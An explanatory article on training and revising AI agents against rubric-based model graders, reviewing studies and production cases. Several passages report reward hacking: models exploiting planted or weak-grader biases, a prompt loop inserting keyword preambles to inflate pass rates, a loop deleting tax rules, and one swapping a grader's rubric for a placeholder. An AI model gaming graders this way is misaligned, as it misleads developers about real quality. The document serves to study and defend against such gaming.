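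Fu and colleagues use the strengths to decide which agents to develop and test next, and still rely on benchmark runs to confirm an improvement. The synthesis agent's developer could likewise use the method to choose which candidates reach the gate. The judge should probably compare finished reports, because instructions that look sensible don't always produce good reports. Its comparisons would then be subject to all the usual grader biases.

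Pairwise comparisons can also form a cycle, where version A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Hamm and Zhang give an example with three versions, scored here on three qualities of a synthesis.

| Quality | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Coverage | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Clarity | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

B beats A on two of the three qualities, C beats B on two, and A beats C on two. A gate that accepts whatever wins on most qualities could replace A with B, B with C and C with A forever. A Bradley–Terry model would give all three the same strength, which would stop the loop but hide that B is much less accurate than A. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this limit of a single strength and suggest separate rankings for different skills.

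### Small losses that add up

A revision can be worth keeping even if it doesn't improve the reports, for instance because it halves their cost. The developer then needs evidence that the candidate isn't much worse. A non-inferiority test, a method from clinical trials, checks whether any loss is smaller than a set margin, the largest loss the developer would accept. With 12 fixes and 5 regressions on 100 tasks, the candidate leads by 7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to +15. The interval includes zero, so this isn't enough evidence that the candidate is better. But the interval lies entirely above −3, so the candidate passes a non-inferiority test with a margin of 3 points.

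The margin is measured on the grader's scale. With the grader from the earlier example, a true loss of 4.3 points is measured as a loss of 3, so a developer who can accept a true loss of 3 points should set the margin at 2.1. TRUST also uses a non-inferiority margin, set at 10 points in its main experiments. When Gao and colleagues increased it, the gate accepted more real improvements but also more revisions that were not improvements.

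A margin limits the loss from one decision, not from a series of them. If the gate allows a loss of 3 points and each weekly revision loses 1, the agent could be 26 points worse after half a year without ever breaking the rule. Checking that the average rises each time doesn't solve this, because one kind of task can decline while the others improve. Hamm and Zhang therefore use two conditions:

- the candidate's average must beat the incumbent's by at least τ;
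- its score in every category must be at least a reference level, the anchor, minus a tolerance η.

The choice of anchor matters most. Suppose τ is 1 point, η is 5 points, and the anchor is the incumbent's score. Each revision of the synthesis agent raises the average by 1 point but lowers its score on questions with little evidence by 5. Every revision passes, and after six the average is up 6 points but the score on those questions is down 30. If the anchor is instead the agent's score at the start, the gate stops the decline after the first revision. The developer can also anchor each category to its best score so far, which protects later gains. With either alternative, no category can fall below its anchor by more than η plus twice the estimation error, however many revisions the gate accepts.

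In simulations where improving one category often harmed another, some category fell more than 20 points below its starting level in 20–58% of runs anchored to the incumbent, but in fewer than 1% of runs with either of the other two anchors. In experiments with a real model, 13 of 30 runs without an anchor had such a loss at some point, always while the average was higher than at the start. In one run, a single revision raised the average from 39% to 61% while geometry fell from 29% to 8%. Later revisions had repaired the damage by the end of every run, so a developer who tested only the final version would have missed it. None of the anchored runs had such a loss, including those anchored to the incumbent. Those runs accepted only about four revisions each, so only the simulations show how losses build up.

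Protecting categories from regression reduced the average gain, which was 37 points when the gate anchored categories to their starting scores and 44 points with greedy acceptance. With 100 tasks per category, a gate strict enough to provide the formal guarantee accepted only one revision in 18,000 simulated runs. Hamm and Zhang used looser margins in their other experiments and had programs mark all the answers. They note that a model grader with an unknown bias would void the guarantee.

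Anchors don't protect an ability that the tasks don't measure. Redundant safeguards are especially easy to lose. If two instructions both stop the synthesis agent from citing retracted papers, deleting one doesn't change any score, so the gate will accept the revision. A later revision that changes the other instruction may then let the agent cite retracted papers, and the gate will catch this only if one of the frozen questions leads to a retracted paper.

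## Training a model against a rubric score

With a regression gate, the grader scores a revision only after a person or model has written it. A developer can also use the grader's scores to make the revision, by updating the model's weights to raise its score, usually with reinforcement learning. Training can use far more feedback than a gate, but it also gives the model far more chances to stumble on answers that the grader overrates.

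### One training step

For the synthesis agent, one step might go like this:

1. The model writes several reports on the same question, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A model grader marks each report on every criterion in the question's rubric, and a formula turns the marks into a score.
3. The training program compares each score with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the model becomes slightly more likely to write the above-average reports and slightly less likely to write the below-average ones.

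A common version, called GRPO, converts each score R into an "advantage",

A = (R − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation,

which sets the direction and strength of the adjustment. Suppose four reports score 10, 7, 7 and 4 out of 14 on the class-size rubric. The mean is 7 and the standard deviation is 2.12, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The two middle reports have no influence, even if one is much more accurate than the other.

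Only score differences within the group affect training. If all four reports meet a criterion, or all four fail it, that criterion doesn't favour any of them. A grading mistake affects training as much as a correct grade does. If the top report earned three of its points for an explanation it only hinted at, training will make such hints more common.

A training run repeats this step hundreds of times. One medical run, discussed below, went through about 12,500 questions five times, with 16 answers to each question each time, for a total of about a million graded answers. A grading mistake that affects one answer in a hundred would occur about 10,000 times in such a run.

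### Rising scores and falling quality

The best-known measurements of this problem predate rubric training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied reward models, which learn from people's choices to predict which answer a person would prefer. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used one large reward model in place of people and treated its "gold" score as the true quality of an answer. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised language models against these proxies.

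The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The researchers measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which indicates how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they started. Let d be its square root. In the simplest method, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the best. The gold score then followed

gold score = d(α − βd),

where α is the initial rate of improvement and β describes how quickly the proxy stops being useful. The score peaks at d = α/2β, and by d = α/β the whole gain has gone. The researchers fitted this formula to results with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

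Larger proxies and more training data raised gold scores. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model worked much like stopping early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The fall requires a kind of error other than simple random error, such as a type of answer that the proxy consistently overrates. With only random error, more optimisation still helps. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise have the same normal distribution. A 10-point gain in the proxy score then brings an average gain of 5 points in quality.

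The amount of human data also limits how far optimisation can go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the gain in true quality can't exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of human comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. If p is 1, going from 300 comparisons to 30,000 raises the logarithm from 6.4 to 11.0, so a hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by only 31%. The paper's experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, closely fitted the same square-root-of-a-logarithm pattern. The formula applies to proxies that learn from comparisons, so it doesn't give a safe limit for training against a rubric.

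Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. The worry, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026), is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

### A grader that misapplies the rubric

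A rubric spells out what a good answer contains, which might make it harder to game than a reward model. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions. For each subject, they ran the training once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, three reference graders from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) used the same rubrics to mark the model's answers to 300 test questions. These marks did not affect the training.

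With the weak grader, the training score rose sharply, while the reference score rose much less and then levelled off. To measure how much of the apparent progress was false, the researchers looked at criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit. They defined the exploitation rate as

weight of newly credited criteria that all three reference graders reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria.

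Suppose the training grader starts crediting three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the reference graders all reject the one with a weight of 3. The exploitation rate is then 3/10, or 30%.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These rates leave out every criterion on which the reference graders disagreed, so they probably understate the problem. But some of the errors happen by chance, because the model writes a new answer at each checkpoint and a weak grader will wrongly credit some of them. That may explain why the weak grader's rate in science was already 63% at the first checkpoint. The rise during training is therefore better evidence of exploitation than the rate at any one checkpoint. In medicine, the rate rose by about the same amount for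 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

A separate medical benchmark, HealthBench, showed the same pattern. With the weak grader, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong grader, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316.

A developer who ran an ordinary validation study could easily have chosen the weak grader to save money. Mahmoud and colleagues compared both training graders with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers. The weak grader's macro-F1 was 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, and the strong grader's was 80.2 and 80.1, a gap of 4 to 6 points. The reference graders matched the experts about as well as the strong grader did, so their scores are a second opinion rather than ground truth.

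The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of mistake, which were about equally common:

- The grader accepts part of what the criterion requires. It asks for the size of the effect and the uncertainty around it, but the report gives only the size.
- The grader credits something the report never states. It asks the report to say that the benefit was confined to younger children, but the report only mentions that most of the trials involved them.
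- The grader accepts something related. It asks for the effect on reading, but the report gives the effect on test scores in general.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these three mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, which barely changed during training. A developer could therefore look for these mistakes before training by testing the grader on reports that almost meet each criterion.

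Running three reference graders throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a warning signal that uses only the model's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the model's instructions and had it write ten answers to each test question. They then calculated how likely the model would be to write those same answers with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it.

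The gap is averaged over tokens, so a gap of −0.1 means that removing the rubric makes each token about 10% less likely on average. As the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it, the gap should shrink towards zero.

In all four runs, the gap tracked the reference score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak graders, the gap stopped shrinking or began to widen in the middle of training, which gave the developer a reason to stop even though the training score kept rising almost to the end. Measuring the gap requires access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

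In the same experiment, the untrained model's answers had a reference score of 0.75 when it could see the medical rubrics, while the model in the weak-grader run never scored above 0.38 without them. A developer who knows the criteria in advance might get better answers by putting them in the instructions than by training on them, though that won't help with a user's question that has no rubric.

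### A rubric that leaves things out

The medical run with the strong grader appeared to succeed. The training and reference scores rose together, HealthBench improved, and the gap in the model's probabilities kept shrinking. Using the rubrics, the reference graders preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions.

Without the rubrics, the same three graders preferred the original model on 78.4% of questions. They also marked both models' answers from 1 to 7:

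| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The weighting of the rubric criteria is a plausible explanation. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing facts that an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

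Among answers to the same question, those that met more inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false barely changed. Much of the loss in accuracy may therefore come from the extra length, as with the synthesis agent's longer reports described earlier.

The researchers still told the graders without the rubrics to count false claims, and to mark a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. Those instructions would count against the trained model. No doctors compared the two models' answers, so the result shows a conflict between two definitions of quality, and a developer still has to decide which is closer to what readers need. Mahmoud and colleagues also did only one run for each combination of subject and grader.

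The overall mark fell less with the strong training grader than with the weak one. In medicine, it fell by 0.95 with the strong grader and 2.26 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65, respectively. But even in the science run with the strong grader, the graders without rubrics preferred the trained model on only 37.6% of questions.

A developer can separate the two causes by changing one thing at a time. If a better grader using the same rubric gives a much lower score, the training grader is misapplying the rubric, which calls for a better grader or clearer criteria. If the better grader rates the new version higher with the rubric but the old version higher without it, the rubric probably leaves something out. The developer can then add criteria, such as a penalty for claims that go beyond the cited trial, or an overall mark alongside the rubric.

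### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make rubrics harder to exploit without rewriting them. They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored answers to questions from a different source. The stronger grader costs about 20 times as much, so the researchers used it only for these checks.

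In ordinary training on medical questions, both graders' scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. A constant difference in strictness between the graders can't explain why their scores moved in opposite directions. Late in the science run, every answer filled the maximum length, and much of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists.

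The proposed remedy removes a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step. All answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The idea is that a trick for satisfying one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is missing, while a generally better answer should still score well. The table gives the stronger grader's scores for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

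| Criteria dropped | Medicine: peak | Medicine: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Randomly dropping criteria made little difference to the peak score but slowed the decline afterward. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points by step 600 with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points in ordinary training. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have produced a model scoring 67.5%, about 10 points above the average late in training with criteria dropped. Random dropping is therefore most useful when a developer can't check the score often enough to find the peak.

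The medical gains may also be partly due to chance. Most results come from a single run, but the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with half the criteria dropped. Those two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1% in the later steps, compared with 23.2% for ordinary training. The largest science model's gain of 6 to 7 points is more convincing, though it also comes from single runs.

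Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria restate one requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, the requirement disappears only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping groups of similar criteria together, which raised the later scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8 comes from the medical model they trained twice, but comparing only the first run of each method gives a loss of 1.1 points.

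Random dropping can't fix a rubric that leaves things out. If no criterion penalises misleading claims, no random selection of criteria will either.

### Planting a known bias in the grader

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly which of the grader's biases the model will exploit or when it will start. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a bias themselves. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the score

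training score = clean score + 0.5 × b,

where b is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The clean score came from a normal rubric grader. The four features were particular words, a particular layout, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. The researchers tried each feature on health questions and on a set of instruction-following tasks.

In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bias. The researchers counted exploitation as starting once the training score had diverged from the clean score and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers. They compared these starting points with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. An odds ratio above 1 means good answers were more likely than bad ones to have the feature.

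| Tasks | Planted preference | Early odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The model tended to find a bias sooner when the feature already appeared about as often in good answers as in bad ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that, in those cases, training on the real task makes the feature more common as it makes good answers more common. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the explanation can help in choosing which features to check first. For the synthesis agent, these might be the number of citations or headings, since good reports often have many of both.

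Once the model found a bias, the share of answers with the favored feature usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. Layout was the exception. When asked directly, the untrained model produced the required layout only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A more capable model might therefore exploit a complicated bias faster.

Training with a biased grader could make the model worse than it was before training. Training with the clean grader raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1.

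The researchers also built an agent that searches training logs for signs of exploitation. It compares early and late answers, guesses the shortcut, and tests that guess by counting. The agent could see the answers and their training scores, but not the clean scores or the planted bias. Its best version found the shortcut in all six runs and dated the shortcut's start to within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed the shortcut in half the runs. All six runs contained a shortcut, so these results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Real graders have several biases at once, a case the researchers left for later work.

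### Rubrics that change during training

Another approach is to rewrite the rubric as the model changes. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) argues that fixed rubrics can't adapt to the new kinds of answer a model produces during training. They also stop providing useful feedback once every answer meets the same criteria. *EvoRubrics* (2026) describes an earlier method in which a strong outside model compares pairs of answers and adds criteria to a growing list.

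DR Tulu, the research agent from Shao and colleagues, learned from rubrics of this kind. Before training, a language model searches the web for each question and writes initial criteria from what it finds, which stay in place throughout training. At each training step, the language model compares several of the agent's answers, along with their search results, and writes new criteria for strengths and faults that the existing ones miss. The training program then discards any new criterion on which all the answers score the same, and keeps a limited number of those on which their scores vary most.

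Criteria added to a rubric during training can catch faults that nobody expected. In one experiment, a model trained to write a survey on one topic included irrelevant Python code in some drafts. The code became less common after the rubric began to penalise it. A new criterion can also penalise an agent for copying its sources word for word to raise its citation score.

The evolving criteria had a modest overall benefit. Without them, the average score was up to 2 points lower, though the difference grew as training went on. Keeping the criteria that separate answers most could also do harm. A criterion can separate answers well because some of them fool the grader. When Yang and colleagues gave more weight to the criteria that best separated answers in medical training, the stronger grader's score late in training was 1.2 points lower than with ordinary training, a difference small enough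 to be chance.

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) goes further and writes a new rubric for each group of answers. It trains the rubric writer partly on how well its criteria separate the answers. If a share v of the answers meets a criterion, the reward for that criterion is

v(1 − v),

which is highest when half the answers meet it and zero when all or none do. This reward doesn't depend on which half is better, so "cites the trials" and "fails to cite the trials" would earn the same. To supply a direction, the rubric writer must also produce criteria that put a separate set of answers in a known order of quality. The rubric writer never sees those answers, so it can't tailor the criteria to them.

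Training with these rubrics raised a small model's score on a set of writing tasks from 57.8 to 64.3, while training with fixed rubrics written by a much larger model raised it to 61.6. In a second round of training, an updated rubric writer produced larger gains than the old one. However, these results come from model graders.

WeChat, the Chinese messaging company behind part of the research, also tested a model trained this way in its search service. People searched more, spent longer and gave more positive reactions, and WeChat adopted the model for all users. These measures have the same weakness as the A/B test that misled OpenAI about GPT-4o. People may search more because they like the answers, or because the first one didn't answer their question.

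A changing rubric can improve training, but its scores no longer measure progress. If half of the current reports always meet each criterion, the average score will be 0.5 in both the first week and the tenth, whether or not the reports have improved. *RARE* (2026) describes a method that replaces only the criteria on which the model has stopped making progress, and keeps the number of criteria and the maximum score the same. Scores still range from 0 to 1, but a score of 0.7 may represent a much better report after the replacement than before.

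Shao and colleagues also found that the training score was a poor guide to benchmark performance across different starting models. A model that skipped the initial stage of imitating GPT-5 reached the highest training score but did much worse on the final benchmarks. The score on the fixed criteria was misleading in the same way, so the changing rubric wasn't the only cause. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned to produce what the training grader scored highly, or that the benchmarks rewarded different qualities. Among runs with the same starting model, higher training scores usually went with better results.

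The synthesis agent's developer can use a changing rubric for training and a fixed test for measuring progress. The test needs its own questions, rubric and reference grader, which neither the agent nor the rubric writer ever sees. It should also compare new reports with stored reports from the original model, without using a rubric. If every new report eventually passes the fixed test, the developer can add harder criteria and regrade the stored reports, as with any change to a gate's rubric.

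## Revising prompts and instructions against a model grader

A loop can also improve an agent without changing its weights, by having a second model read the grader's comments and rewrite the agent's prompts or tools. This takes far fewer attempts than training. The medical training run described earlier graded about a million answers, while one of the prompt searches below ran its agent only 240 times. Fewer attempts give the loop fewer chances to find a weakness in the grader, but several of these loops still found one.

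### Reward hacking without training

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, showed that a model's scores can diverge from quality even when no model is being trained. They call this in-context reward hacking, because it happens within the text the model is reading. The same model scored a college application essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric, suggested improvements, and then rewrote the essay. It did this for five rounds on each of 23 human-written essays. People with a humanities background then graded every version using the same rubric. Three people graded each version, and no grader saw two versions of the same essay.

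When GPT-3.5 was both writer and judge, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Only for grammar and punctuation did both sets of scores keep rising. A second GPT-3.5 judge, which saw one essay at a time and none of the conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. It had the same weights and rubric as the first judge, so the conversation caused the first judge's inflated scores.

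The researchers then varied how many earlier rounds the author and judge could each see. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and the gap was wider with three shared rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that two copies of a model with the same context misread the rubric in the same way. GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and the human scores for its essays were rising again by the end.

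A developer can easily copy the safeguard by grading each draft in a fresh conversation, but it may not work for long. The second judge's scores never influenced the essays, so the study doesn't show what would happen if the loop started optimising against those scores.

### A research agent with rewritten prompts

The essay loop revised only its output. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test of a loop that revises a research agent's prompts. The agent has one prompt for an orchestrator, which plans the work and writes the report, and another for a researcher, which searches a fixed collection of news articles. GPT-5.4 ran both parts, and GPT-5.5 rewrote the prompts using GEPA, the prompt optimiser that Hu and Tang also tested. GEPA gives the rewriting model complete logs of a few tasks, with written comments on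 what went wrong, and keeps several promising versions of the prompts so that the search doesn't depend on just one.

The reward for each report was

R = answer gate × weighted sum of four citation scores.

The gate is zero if the report's answer is wrong, so good citations can't make up for a wrong answer. The four scores cover whether each cited link exists in the collection, whether the source is about the claim, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether the references are numbered properly. Model graders judged relevance and support.

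The researchers used 24 tasks for rewriting the prompts, another 24 for choosing between versions, and 500 for the final test. No topic appeared in more than one set. They repeated the whole search three times with different random seeds.

| Run | Gain on the 24 tasks used for choosing | Gain on the 500 test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 |

In the first run, the test reward rose from 0.702 to 0.781, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.051 to 0.107 for the gain. The reward rose on 287 tasks, fell on 147 and stayed the same on 66. The gain was real in all three runs. However, a developer who looked only at the 24 tasks would have overestimated it every time, by a factor of about 2.6 in the first run.

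The useful changes to the prompts were simple rules that told the agent to put the answer first, give each claim its own citation, check that the cited page supports the claim, and cite only links from the collection. On 200 of the test tasks, the scores for working links, relevance and support each rose by about 0.09, though support was still the lowest at 0.62.

Nearly half of the winning prompt was a list of training questions with their answers and sources, and some of those answers were wrong. Lumer and colleagues attribute the inflated score on the 24 tasks to the winner's curse, since the loop had picked the best of seven versions on a small set of noisily graded tasks. The list could hardly have helped with those tasks, because they covered different topics. When the researchers ran the agent on the training questions, the reward rose by 0.090, about as much as on new topics, and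 the share of correct answers didn't change.

They then deleted the memorised answers from the winning prompt, along with two examples that contained answers, and compared three prompts on 100 of the test tasks. The first prompt scored 0.684, the stripped version 0.731 and the full winning prompt 0.767. The total gain of 0.083 is statistically significant, but neither step is significant alone, so the test doesn't show that the deletions did any harm.

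Lumer and colleagues call the stripped version a hand-written recipe and suggest that a practitioner could write down the rules and skip the search. That goes a little too far, because they made the recipe by cutting text from the optimised prompt, so the search had already found the rules. A fairer test would be to have a few experienced developers write a prompt without seeing the optimised one.

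The rule about putting the answer first also made some answers worse. On the 200 tasks, the agent gained a correct answer on 12 with the new prompt and lost one on 6, sometimes because it committed to a wrong answer where it had hedged before. The change is worth making when every question has a known answer. But a synthesis agent often gets questions that can't be answered from the evidence, and on those the same rule could make its reports worse without lowering this reward. The agent also used about 32% more tokens per question with the new prompt, mostly because it read more.

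### Comments on each fault or a single score

Lumer and colleagues next varied the feedback the optimiser received from each grading. In the main version, the rewriting model received a comment on each citation score. The researchers compared this with three alternatives, ran each version twice, and tested every resulting prompt on the same 120 new tasks with the same grader.

| Grading and feedback | Gain on the tasks used for choosing | Gain on new tasks |
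|---|---|---|
| Comments on each score | +0.118 | +0.075 |
| Comments, but only three possible marks | +0.150 | +0.079 |
| Comments, with every report graded three times | +0.109 | +0.059 |
| A single overall number | +0.040 | −0.021 |

Finer marks and repeated grading made no clear difference to the gain, although repeated grading made the two runs more alike. Removing the comments eliminated the gain. In one of the two runs that returned only a single number, the optimiser accepted no revisions. In the other, the reward rose on the tasks used to choose revisions and fell on new ones. Two runs are too few to conclude that a single number makes an agent worse, but they suggest that it gives the rewriting model very little information about what to fix. A reward of 0.6 could mean that a link was dead, that a page was off topic or that a figure was wrong, and each fault needs a different instruction.

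The agent, the rewriting model and the graders all came from OpenAI, so the new prompts might have scored well because of biases the models share. To check this, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 regrade 12 of the test tasks. Its grades showed a gain of 0.129, compared with 0.069 from the original graders on the same tasks. One researcher also labelled a few dozen citations without seeing the graders' verdicts. Claude and the original grader each agreed with those labels 80% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. Most of the original grader's mistakes were lenient, and it often accepted a source that covered a closely related topic but didn't support the claim.

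The evidence from twelve tasks and one human annotator makes it unlikely that shared tastes produced the whole gain. The study didn't test whether readers would prefer the new reports. Its reward measures whether the answer is right and the citations are sound, but not whether the argument is coherent.

### What went wrong at PROCTOR

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running prompt-rewriting loops in production. Nine of the ten sets of tasks involved reviewing contracts or checking compliance with company policy, and the tenth involved rating the quality of code. The paper also describes PROCTOR, the system Wahi built in response to the failures.

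In one of these loops, a grader compared the agent's explanation of a fault in a contract with a human reviewer's explanation. The grader weighted certain keywords heavily. The rewriting model exploited this, without breaking any rule, by adding an instruction to begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of those keywords. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding faults.

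A second failure began with bad labels. The program that turned reviewers' comments into labels treated a clause as compliant whenever a certain phrase was missing, so it gave a passing label to an agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly pointed out the omission, but the grader followed the label and counted this as a mistake. To correct the supposed mistake, the loop deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

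An early prototype revised the instructions of the code grader itself to bring its ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, closer to those of experts. One revision replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The grader then produced text without ratings, and the program's error handling silently filled in a 3 for everything. The experts' ratings were closer to 3 than to the grader's usual 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop selected the placeholder. A person found the problem during an audit.

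Agents with access to stored answers also got inflated scores.

A stronger grader would have prevented only the first of these failures. The loop would have kept the tax rules if someone had checked the label before letting it act on the disagreement. The empty rubric would not have been selected if the program had treated a missing rating as an error instead of a 3.

Wahi also tried to improve the code grader by rewriting its instructions, and compared its ratings with reference ratings for 54 code directories.

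| Round | Change | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions, to reduce leniency | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | A cap on the rating for server memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | A cap for a similar fault in user interfaces | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the rating | 51.9% | 0.57 |

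Four attempts to reword the rubric did not help. The sixth round kept the wording but made the grader write its reasons before its rating. According to Wahi, a grader that gives its rating first then invents reasons to justify it. Wahi concludes that limiting what a grader can do works better than giving it more advice.

That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The grader matched the rating for 25 of the 54 directories in the first round and 28 in the last. The drop in average error is more convincing. Experts had rated only 15 of the directories, and a model tuned to agree with them had rated the other 39, so the table mostly measures agreement with another model. Asking for reasons first doesn't always help. It lowered the accuracy of one of the trained story graders in *LitBench*, but a developer can test the change in an afternoon.

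These results also show the danger of tuning a grader on a few examples. The tuned grader matched 80% of the ratings on a subset of 15 directories, but the same instructions matched 51.9% on all 54.

### PROCTOR's safeguards

PROCTOR divides the loop among four roles so that no single model can push through a bad change. A Critic reads the failed training cases and explains why they failed, but may not write prompt text. An Optimizer turns the explanation into a small patch, but can't run the tests or apply it. A Teacher reads the patch and judges whether it is general, concise and workable. The Orchestrator runs the tests and is the only role that can change the agent's prompt. The other three start each round with no memory of earlier rounds.

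Let S be the current prompt and p a patch. M(p) is 1 if the patch passes a set of mechanical checks, and T(p) is 1 if the Teacher approves it. The Orchestrator applies the patch only if

M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1,

and keeps it only if

R(S with p) ≥ R(S),

where R is the pass rate on the training cases. The mechanical checks limit a patch to one new example and, in most cases, two edits. They also reject instructions to open files or run commands, and make sure that the prompt still asks for the expected output format. The Teacher can't overrule a failed check.

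The last condition is weaker than the statistical gates described earlier because it accepts ties, relies on a single run, and uses cases the Critic has studied. PROCTOR also tracks the pass rate on held-out cases, but only as a warning of overfitting. Its best evidence of a general improvement comes from the largest set, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. Wahi thinks such similar gains are unlikely to be a coincidence. But the held-out gain is only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged set could move the result by one case.

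A cleverer safeguard is a test case that no honest agent can pass. Wahi got the idea from a mistake in a set of contract questions, where the reference answer called the full stop in a standard opening paragraph a fatal violation. No sensible reading of the contract leads to that answer. An agent that gets a perfect score on a set containing such a case must have obtained the answer some other way, so the system halts and starts an audit. For class sizes, a developer could add a question whose reference answer is an effect from a made-up trial. The developer should leave these cases out of the ordinary score and keep them away from the rewriting model, or the loop might learn from them.

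In about 50 rounds across all ten sets, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals:

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the patch | 6 |
| The patch told the agent to use files or commands | 3 |
| Too many new examples | 2 |
| Placeholder instead of a rubric | 1 |
| The agent passed an impossible case | 1 |

The Teacher had approved all six of the patches that lowered the pass rate, including one that cut it from 88.9% to 33.3%. Evidently, a model can't tell from reading a patch how the agent will behave with it, so running the tests is essential. The tests also account for nearly all of the cost. In the run with 100 cases, they used about 45 million tokens, while diagnosing the faults, writing the patch and reviewing it used about 15,000.

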